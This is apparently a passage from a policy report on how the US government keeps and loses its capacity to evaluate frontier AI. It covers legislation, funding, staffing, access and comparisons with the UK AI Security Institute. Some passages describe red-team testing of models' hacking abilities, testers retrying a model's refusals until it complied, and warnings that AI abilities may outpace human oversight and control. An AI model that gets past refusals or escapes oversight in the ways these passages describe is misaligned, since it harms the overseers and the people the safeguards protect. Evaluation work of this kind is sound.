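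Ball later became the main author of the AI Action Plan, and Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes him as the incoming head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI. He made his case for the centre more than a year earlier, so the OpenAI job is a weak reason to discount it.

IFP puts more weight on what officials don't know. Developers keep much of their knowledge secret, and policymakers get only rare, vague briefings. For example, IFP thinks nobody in government has the resources to determine whether AI systems already running on classified networks have flaws that an attacker could exploit. It also points to the confusion in spring 2026 after Anthropic released Claude Mythos. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve summoned bank chiefs, and weeks later the agency that defends critical infrastructure still couldn't use the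 model.

A larger centre might not have prevented all of that. It could have warned officials earlier about what Mythos could do, but the infrastructure agency's problem was a lack of access, which better measurement wouldn't have fixed. IFP has an interest here because it is a think tank that wants the government to adopt its proposals. It also consulted people at leading evaluation organisations, who would be natural candidates for the centre's jobs and contracts.

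Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee on 21 April. They called standards and test methods "prerequisites" for an effective federal framework on AI, and asked for more money for NIST and the centre without naming a figure. The signatories include the consumer group Public Knowledge, the software company Workday, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI and the University of California, Berkeley. Universities may hope for NIST grants, and a software company can reassure its customers by pointing to a recognised standard. The letter shows that NIST has broad support, but it is so general that almost anyone could sign it, which makes it weak evidence for any particular design.

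OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a test that models must pass before the government buys them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements depend on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. Someone has to develop those methods first, which strengthens the case for the centre. OpenAI has a stake in the proposal because the rules would apply to its own models and its competitors'.

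These groups probably find it easier to agree because the centre can't give anyone orders. Ball wrote that its lack of regulatory powers removed most of his worries about how such a body might behave. If Congress gave the centre the power to block releases, some of this support could disappear.

### A founding statute

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, has led the effort to write the centre into law. In January 2026 he told a hearing that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to start its own agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that Congress should make the centre permanent but wanted it to focus on standards.

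Obernolte's bill is the AI Security and Innovation Act. The version he took to committee in June, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the commerce secretary to establish the centre within NIST, so a later secretary could not close it without a new law. The bill would also give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The September 2026 order that led to the latest renaming covered only documents with no basis in statute, so it probably would not have affected a name set by Congress.

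The bill also addresses the centre's exclusion from important decisions, such as the restriction of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The centre's director would take part in any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council, but no one would have to follow the director's advice. Transformer reports that Chris Fall, then the director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials earlier in the dispute, while others made the decisions.

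The bill would do less to protect the director. The secretary would have to appoint one within three months, but the bill sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal. It would not have kept Collin Burns in the job, which he held for four days. Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate the centre from political influence, but this is more convincing as an argument about preventing the centre's closure than about preventing its director's removal. Congress could also protect directors by setting a term of several years and requiring the secretary to give a reason for ending it early.

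A statute can also lock in the wrong mission, because Congress could take years to correct a mistake. H.R. 9363 lists seven kinds of security threat, and some may be outdated within a few years. It also requires the centre to support American leadership in AI, an awkward duty for a team that has to find faults in American models.

The bill leaves some room for change. The director would work with other agencies to define which AI systems the centre covers, could update that definition, and could take other actions needed for the centre's general purposes. At the June meeting, the House Science Committee added AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves to the bill. The greater risk is probably that a statute leaves out a whole subject. Rep. Valerie Foushee proposed child safety assessments but withdrew the amendment.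 A director who shared Kratsios's priorities could also put most of the staff on standards, because the bill requires evaluations but sets no minimum number.

Some people will worry that a protected body could outlive its use. NIST's manufacturing partnership kept its funding in 2026 although the administration had requested none, which anyone who thinks the programme wasteful could take as a warning. H.R. 9363 addresses this worry by expiring five years after it becomes law, unless Congress renews it, and by requiring a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals and measures of success.

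Five years is a short term for a bill meant to provide continuity. An engineer who joined in the fourth year would not know whether the centre's legal protection would last. An independent review in the fourth year, with no automatic expiry, would let Congress end a useless programme without creating that uncertainty.

### Steadier money

Obernolte called the $20 million a year in his bill "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, Roll Call reported. He accepted that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer's explanation is that House rules stop a bill like this from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Obernolte's earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, had included $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop.

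Congress could end the centre's dependence on late budgets and temporary loans by approving several years of funding at once, whereas a higher authorization would not have ended it. Congress already provides some money for veterans' medical care a year in advance, so that a late budget doesn't interrupt treatment. Three years of guaranteed money for staff and computing would let the centre's managers make job offers and sign contracts before the annual budget was final.

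Lawmakers may dislike giving up yearly control of the centre's budget. They could keep some control by guaranteeing only its basic costs and deciding on any expansion each year, using the report that H.R. 9363 requires.

### Better pay and borrowed staff

Higher pay would help the centre compete for candidates it loses to industry. H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary rate, well above the ordinary ceiling. That still wouldn't match the largest offers from developers, but some people already accept less, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and is now the centre's head of AI safety.

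Fifteen better-paid posts would make a large difference to a team of a few dozen, but a much smaller one to a team the size of the UK institute. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that amendment too.

Faster hiring could again leave the centre with experts on probation, which H.R. 9363 doesn't mention. If the centre hired 15 experts this way and a new administration repeated the dismissals of early 2025, the best-paid specialists could be among the easiest to remove. Congress could prevent this by shortening their probation or requiring a written finding of poor performance before dismissal.

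Borrowed staff have some protection because they still have a job elsewhere. IFP suggests using the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, under which universities, state and local governments and some non-profits can lend people to federal agencies. Federal agencies can also lend staff to each other, sometimes without charge. A professor on loan would not be a newly hired civil servant on probation, and a biologist from the Energy Department could bring a security clearance and years of relevant experience. The act doesn't cover loans from private companies. That avoids the kind of conflict that reportedly ended Burns's appointment, but it excludes the employers with the most experience of frontier models.

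The drawback is that institutions that lend staff can ask for them back. Staff loans from universities usually last up to two years at first, so the centre would need permanent staff to learn from each visitor and train the next one. H.R. 9363 would also permit staff exchanges with similar teams abroad, except in countries the United States classes as foreign adversaries. A few months at the UK institute might be especially useful to American testers, since the two teams already work together.

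### A supporting foundation

The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act would create a non-profit foundation to support NIST. Companies and charities could give it money for fellowships and for joint projects that are hard to run under government rules. Members have introduced the bill in two successive Congresses, but it has not passed. IFP sees the foundation as a supplement to public money and says the centre would still need appropriations for its core work.

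The foundation could keep a fellowship programme going through a late budget or a hiring freeze, but it would not have protected the centre's directors or reversed the halt to its reports.

Accepting money from companies is risky for a tester. If OpenAI paid for a fellow who then evaluated an OpenAI model, few people would trust a favourable result. Congress could bar developers from funding work on their own models, or let the foundation fund only training and general research, not evaluations. Charities can also have strong views on AI, so the foundation would need to publish its donors.

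### A duty to publish

H.R. 9363 would not reliably prevent another halt to public assessments like the one in June 2026, because the director "may" publish an evaluation but does not have to. A director who can be dismissed at any time may not want to publish one against the White House's wishes.

A legal duty would make publication the default. The director would have to publish the results for a model within, say, 60 days of its release, leaving out specific details that could help an attacker. Officials could withhold more only for a reason covered by the law's exceptions. The centre could still misjudge what to withhold, but nobody could end the reports just by issuing an instruction.

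The bill's confidentiality rule could limit publication further. The centre would have to keep private anything a company gives it, unless the company agreed to release it. It isn't clear whether this would cover scores from the centre's own tests of a model the company supplied. If it did, American developers could block bad results, and the public record might still consist mostly of results for Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

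Developers might well refuse voluntary tests if they expected embarrassing headlines, but British experience suggests that they can cooperate despite some publicity. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT 5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, describe several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. The developers controlled those documents, though, and had probably fixed or reduced many of the problems before publication. A government team could give developers time to fix or reduce problems and a chance to reply, without letting them decide whether the results are published.

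A smaller step would be to publish a yearly count of completed evaluations, including those that stay secret. The centre's figure of more than 40 comes from the announcement that the Commerce Department deleted in May 2026. With a regular count, Congress could at least see whether the team was still testing models. The one firm duty of this kind in H.R. 9363 would require the centre to publish its definition of the AI systems it covers, whereas the threshold under Trump's June order is classified.

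### Voluntary and compelled access

The UK institute has achieved a lot by asking developers for early access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but they also want it to develop work that doesn't depend on early access, because the White House's September 2026 request to developers interrupted that access for 17 days.

A British law requiring companies to allow testing might not have helped much. The main developers are American, so the US government could have asked a company to refuse what British law demanded. The US government has more ways to punish or reward these companies, and a company could also have delayed its British release. A legal right to test would therefore be worth more to the United States than to Britain.

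The European Union has more leverage because of its large market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask for documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including source code. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

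The EU's powers would probably have been of little use for testing before release, which is the work Britain does best. The AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and it is unclear how far that exemption extends. So companies can withdraw the early access they give Britain, while the EU's access, which they can't lawfully refuse, may come later. The EU's powers are only four months old, so it is too soon to tell how well they work.

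A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the US government a broad right to test AI models through an evaluation programme at the Energy Department. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part before release. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would face daily fines for breaking the rules. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework is less detailed, but would also require developers to give qualified testers the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cantwell is now in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee.

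Requiring access by law could make helpful developers wary. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make the company's engineers explain a strange result or mention a weakness nobody has asked about. Lawyers who expect a test to lead to a penalty will tell staff to answer only the questions they are asked.

H.R. 9363 protects voluntary cooperation by barring any American government from regulating an activity based on what a company shares about it. Developers would have less reason to hide problems. But if a company told the centre about a dangerous ability, officials might be unable to use that information to restrict the model. An exception for immediate threats to life or national security would solve most of this problem.

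A better arrangement would keep testing voluntary by default but give the government a legal right to demand access when a developer refuses. Most companies would have a reason to cooperate early, and the government would not depend entirely on their goodwill. The EU's law has a mild version of this, since its AI Office can open a structured discussion with a company before demanding access.

A reserve power can still be misused. After a draft bill from Anthropic leaked, Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote that emergency shutdown orders and broad rule-making powers are the easiest for a president to abuse against a disfavoured company (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also thought the draft's rules on auditors' access to information might violate the Fourth Amendment, which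 restricts government searches. A right to test a model is less dangerous than a right to shut it down, but it would still need limits on what testers could take and a way for companies to appeal to a court.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

By early December 2026, Congress also had three proposals that went well beyond H.R. 9363. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in who would do the testing:

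| Bill | Who would test | Power over releases | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | The US centre, by voluntary agreement | None | Cleared committee 29–0 in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Revised by Rep. Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval needed before release | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff |
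| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary can block a release | Discussion draft |

FRONTIER would add the least to the government's own ability to test. The July version would have created an under secretary for AI security to license the private verifiers and receive incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The under secretary would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the bill did too little to set up the under secretary's office. It also pointed out that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it. A dangerous model trained with computing below that threshold would therefore stay outside the rules.

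MONITOR would make officials' technical judgement more important, because developers could not release an advanced model without their approval. Officials would have to decide whether a verifier's tests were good enough, often while a developer was losing sales. An office without its own testers would struggle to question a verifier's report, and might approve or refuse models mainly on trust. Neither bill would strengthen evaluation capacity much unless Congress also paid for a government team that could repeat some of the tests.

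SAFE would do the most. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The centre could require meaningful human oversight, a power that Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. It could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities, but to enforce that limit it would have to test models repeatedly during development. Even five evaluators at each of the five developers that work with the centre would take 25 people, which could be most of the present team.

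The timing is also awkward, because the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would not begin for 18 months. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without having the embedded evaluators who are supposed to find out whether it is dangerous. Congress could reduce this problem by first passing H.R. 9363, or a similar bill, so that the centre could begin hiring while officials wrote the other rules.

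None of these bills is close to becoming law. Obernolte and Trahan split their 269-page draft into 11 bills to avoid sending it through as many as eight committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-September, none of the bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor, though Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

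Bipartisan support for the stronger proposals has also shrunk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July version, but Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of Trahan's revision. SAFE has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who released its outline with two Democrats on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

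Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still need at least four Republican senators to end debate on most bills, and Trump's signature. Some incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special House panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees. H.R. 9363 has the easiest path to passage because it passed its committee unanimously and gives nobody new power over developers.

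## What is lost when an evaluation team shrinks

A statute could keep the US centre open and still leave it unable to test a new model well. The five parts of evaluation capacity deteriorate at different speeds, and a government can store only some of them for later use. Test files keep fairly well, at least physically, but skill, trust and permission don't.

### Tests and software

A departing team can leave behind its questions, simulated networks, logs and scoring code. A new team would have to fix whatever broke as other software changed, but that is ordinary engineering. The bigger problem is that old tests no longer distinguish between good models.

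This has happened quickly with the UK institute's hacking tests. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release publicly, succeeded at those tasks 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the two governments later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, but The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos solved it in three of ten attempts in May 2026.

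A team that stopped running its cyber tests in April 2025 and resumed a year later would have found that the best model could complete most of its hardest tasks. AISI said in April that simulated networks without defenders would soon be too easy to use for ranking the leading models, and it planned harder ones with active monitoring and incident response.

IFP is more optimistic and thinks that evaluations, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so the US centre could hire engineers early and move them to other work later. The British experience with cyber tests contradicts this. IFP's assumption may hold better in fields where models improve more slowly, but a budget based on it could easily leave too little for replacing tests.

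Keeping test questions in storage protects them from leaking. To test a closed model on a developer's servers, a team has to send it the questions, so using them often exposes them more than storing them does. Leaks are also hard to detect, because a model that has seen the answers just looks more capable.

### Skill that leaves with people

Some of what testers know is easy to write down in instructions that anyone could follow. For example, when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the UK institute's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), the testers retried until it complied.

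Other problems need more judgement. On The Last Ones, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the progress curves whether such stalls came from too little hacking skill or from trouble sustaining a long plan. An experienced tester has a sense of which transcripts to read next, which tools to add, and when a low score looks wrong. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents don't fully record.

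Harry Collins's classic study of tacit knowledge, *The TEA Set* (1974), followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. Collins found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone. The scientists who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one running. An AI evaluation is easier to copy than a laser because the software can be copied exactly, but choosing how to elicit an unfamiliar model's capabilities seems more like building the laser.

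If he is right, a few weeks of overlap between a tester and a successor may be worth more than a thick handover document. Managers can arrange that overlap when someone finishes a planned two-year tour, but not when the government dismisses people in a day.

Small teams are especially likely to lose all their experience of a subject. Suppose each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. If only one person covers biological weapons, the team has a 20% chance of losing all its experience of the subject that year. With two people the chance falls to 4%, and with three to under 1%. These figures understate the risk because they assume that people leave independently of each other, when a political dispute or a round of layoffs can push out several at once.

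People who leave still have their skills, and a tester who joins a developer may come back knowing more. But one who spends two years on unrelated work will have missed several generations of models, and knowing how to prompt GPT-5 isn't much help with its successors.

Losing staff may also make it harder to recruit replacements. When the layoffs were still only a threat, Frazier (2025) argued in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that worries about job security might deter AI experts who had considered government work. He compared the roughly 500 threatened jobs at NIST with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022. That comparison overstates the danger, because many of the 500 worked on semiconductor subsidies and NIST ultimately dismissed far fewer people. But his point about recruitment doesn't depend on the number, because news of a possible layoff may keep candidates away even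 if the layoff never happens.

### What studies of turnover find

Some of the best research on turnover in public services concerns schools, because pupils' test scores give researchers something to measure. *How Teacher Turnover Harms Student Achievement* (Ronfeldt, Loeb and Wyckoff, 2013) used about 850,000 observations of New York City fourth and fifth graders over eight years. It compared the same grade in the same school in years of high and low teacher turnover, which removes many of the fixed differences between schools.

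Replacing all the teachers in a grade lowered scores by roughly 6–10% of a standard deviation compared with replacing none, depending on the subject and the statistical model. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th–48th. Pupils whose own teachers had stayed also did worse in some results. This suggests that departures disrupt the people who remain, perhaps because they have to spend time training newcomers.

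*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) studies a case closer to the American situation. It compares Brazilian towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Because such close results are nearly random, the two groups should otherwise be similar. Where a new party took over, municipal schools replaced more of their headteachers and teachers, and pupils scored 0.05–0.08 standard deviations lower. Schools that the town didn't control showed no such drop. The comparison captures everything a new mayor changed in the schools, so the staff changes may not explain the whole effect.

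These effects are real but small, and a sceptic could fairly cite them as evidence that public services survive turnover. They may not apply to a team of a few dozen specialists, though. Cities employ thousands of teachers who can do roughly the same job, and the curriculum changes slowly. An AI testing team may have only one person who understands a particular simulated network, and the field changes every few months, so each departure probably does more harm. But a new tester from a developer might know things that nobody in government does, whereas a new teacher is usually less experienced than the old one.

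The school studies therefore support the direction of the effect and the idea that remaining staff suffer too, but their percentages shouldn't be applied to AI evaluation teams. Nobody seems to have measured what happens to the quality of AI evaluations when testers leave, and doing so would be difficult with so few teams in the world.

### Computing, access and authority

Computing power is the easiest part to restore, because a government can buy it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. Ten runs with Opus 4.6 would cost about $850.

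Evaluation teams need more and more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to test models. The UK institute allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier hacking tasks, 50 million on its harder ones, and 100 million on its simulated networks. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100 million limit.

Even a strong team can lose access to models suddenly. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK institute, the first time it had left the institute out of such testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1. Later that month, a White House request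 cut off access to other new models for 17 days. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

A weaker team might lose access to models faster. Developers have some reason to share a model early if testers find faults they can fix, and less reason if the only engineer they trusted has left. Even with a written agreement on file, the team has to maintain its relationships with developers.

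Security clearances, the government's permission to see classified material, are tied to jobs that need them, so someone who leaves loses access immediately. By long-standing American practice, a person who returns within about two years can often avoid a full new investigation. A replacement who has never held a clearance may wait months to see the threat information behind a test.

Authority is easily lost unless it is written into statute. The US centre's permission to publish model assessments came from officials, and officials withdrew it in June 2026 without changing the centre's budget or dismissing any testers.

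### A series with a gap in it

A team that stops testing also can no longer compare one year's results with the next. The UK institute's work on open-weight models shows why this matters. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can remove its safeguards and no one can recall the model. The gap between open and closed models gives hospitals, banks and software companies time to prepare, because they can see what the best closed model does to their defences before a similar one is available to everybody.

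To estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 of its 96 hacking tasks, found a closed model that did about as well as the open one, and counted the months between their releases. It used only those 70 so that it could compare the results with earlier ones. AISI had estimated a gap of 6 to 10 months from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. Its headline estimate in 2026 was 4 to 7 months.

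| Test | Open model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| UK internal tests | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 |
| UK hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| UK hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| UK simulated network (The Last Ones) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Over 7 |
| US centre's general benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |

The headline overstates how certain the narrowing is. The old and new ranges overlap, the new one comes from only two models, and DeepSeek's performance on The Last Ones falls outside the new range. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try especially hard to draw out their abilities. On the separate hacking tasks, though, both models were closer to the frontier than any open model in the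 2025 range.

If the UK institute had closed in autumn 2025 and reopened the following summer, it could still have found a gap of 4 to 7 months, but officials would have relied on the old estimate in the meantime. At the midpoint of each range, they would have expected about eight months to prepare when they had about five and a half. A bank that scheduled its security work to finish just in time would have finished ten weeks late.

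The reopened team could have repaired some of the series by rerunning the open models of 2025, which are still downloadable. Closed models are harder to retest because developers retire old versions, and a model released and retired while the team was shut might never be available for testing. The team would also need the old tasks and settings, and enough notes to know what its predecessors had done.

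Using another country's estimate wouldn't have worked either. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers a broader set of abilities than hacking. Someone who used it to fill the gap in the British estimates would have seen 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 8 in 2026, and concluded that nothing had changed. Both estimates can be right, because they measure different things.

### What the US centre could have said about Mythos

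Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Confusion followed despite what IFP calls over a year of warning, and IFP uses this as part of its case for a larger US centre.

CISA, the infrastructure agency, waited a long time for Anthropic's Mythos model. Axios reported on 21 April that the NSA was already using it, but in early June CISA still didn't have access, though it was imminent, according to Defense One (2026). IFP can't show that a shortage of evaluators caused this. Anthropic had already briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on what Mythos could do. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had made dealing with the company awkward for everyone. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) found in *Lack of White House guidance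 has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agencies' technology leaders had no clear direction on how to obtain the model or use it on their networks.

The US centre was also testing Mythos's hacking ability by 14 April, a week after the announcement, according to a Politico story summarised in Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*. Reuters could not confirm this at the time. If it is true, the small American team had access when it needed it.

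IFP's phrase about a year of warning also slightly weakens its argument. If officials had been warned for a year and done nothing, they might have ignored a better measurement too.

Still, the British results suggest what a larger centre could have added. In November 2025 the UK institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. An American team with the same data could have told the White House about the acceleration some weeks before Mythos arrived. It would not have predicted Mythos itself, which, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, went well beyond both trends.

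After the announcement, officials lacked a clear account of how worried to be, which a larger team could have given them. Senator Mark Warner told a June hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) then reported a milder version from an unnamed US official, who said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that fast. The British evaluation drew this sort of distinction carefully, saying that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but that its tests couldn't settle whether the model could defeat a well-defended one.

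A comparison with other models would also have been useful. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the administration in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, an order restricting only one company's models would protect less than it seemed to. The US centre may have told officials this in private. Given its small part in the June decision, the centre may also have had the answer without officials asking for it.

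### The British letter and the American silence

In April the British government had findings from its own institute and used them within days. Liz Kendall, the cabinet minister responsible for technology, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, signed an open letter asking company boards to treat cybersecurity as a "board-level priority", according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The Record adds that the letter cited the institute's Mythos evaluation, so any business that received it could read the evidence and its caveats.

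The institute had more influence in November. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and the institute published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

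Burnham read the main conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

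The letter deserves only part of the credit. The week before, a cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and Burnham said that AI tools had helped the attackers. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, a day before the date on the letter. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised", and that the delay reflected poorly on him. The attack also shows that a government with a world-class testing team can still have poorly protected computers.

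The letter was two directors' judgement about where the technology was heading, not a test result, and they said how unsure they were. But they had a lot of evidence to base it on, because the institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together the first two years of results. A team that had closed for one of those years could have written a similar letter, but with much less evidence.

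The US centre, whose public model assessments stopped in July, has issued no public warning like this one. White House officials may be getting private briefings, but without a public warning, Congress, companies and the public can't check what the president hears. A letter might not have changed Trump's mind anyway. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts Burnham's speech with Trump's dismissal of guardrails in September. The British case needed a prime minister who wanted evidence as well as an evaluator who could supply it.

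### How much sharing limits the loss

Cuts arguably matter less than they used to, because much of the work is now public. AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, is free, and in June 2026 AISI also released an Engineering Playbook that opens up parts of the research systems behind its tests. It has agreed to work more closely with Australia's AI Safety Institute and signed a joint statement on AI safety with Germany. A rebuilt American team could start with British software, the International Network's guidance and several years of published results, hardly any of which the founders of the first teams had in 2023.

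The two governments can also assess models together, as NIST and the UK institute did with Kimi K3 within a week of its release. If one team had been too small to test the model, the other could probably have done most of the work.

This does reduce the loss, mainly for tests and software, which were already the easiest parts to store. Inspect can run a thousand attempts at a task, but a new tester can't learn from it that the score is suspiciously low. Trusted allies can also exchange private questions, but only if both sides have people to use them.

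Access is a bigger weakness, as September's interruption showed. If a future administration both cut the US centre and restricted foreign testers, the British backup would fail just when Washington needed it. An ally also cannot easily examine AI systems on classified American networks, and cannot be expected to set its priorities by what the commerce secretary wants to know.

Britain might help a depleted US centre most by lending it experienced testers, who could work beside new recruits for a few months and teach them what the manuals leave out. But those testers would be away from their own work at a time when the UK institute has had to replace its hardest tests within a year.

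## Whether developers and private evaluators can fill the gap

Britain could lend a depleted American team only a few testers at a time. AI developers have thousands of staff, and several private evaluators (non-government organisations that test models, usually by agreement with the developer) already work with them. If developers and private evaluators could test models as well as a government team, cutting the US centre would matter much less.

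### The case for relying on them

A developer has a new model before anyone else does, knows what went into its training, and can test it on its own computers for as long as it likes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI research, influence operations, child safety and many other subjects. A government team of a few dozen people would struggle to cover so many subjects for every release. Some of the results are unflattering. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

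Private evaluators can't match that range, but some have more money than the US centre. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR's *Updates* page records about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times the centre's annual allocation. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October. METR's *Careers* page advertises salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which the civil service can't offer. METR also published its findings on Opus 5.5 the same day as Anthropic's own report, two months after the US centre's last public assessment of a model.

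Even so, METR struggles to hire enough researchers, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders, while the UK institute has over 100. The case for replacing government teams with private evaluators is therefore stronger on money and speed than on staffing.

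### The September pact

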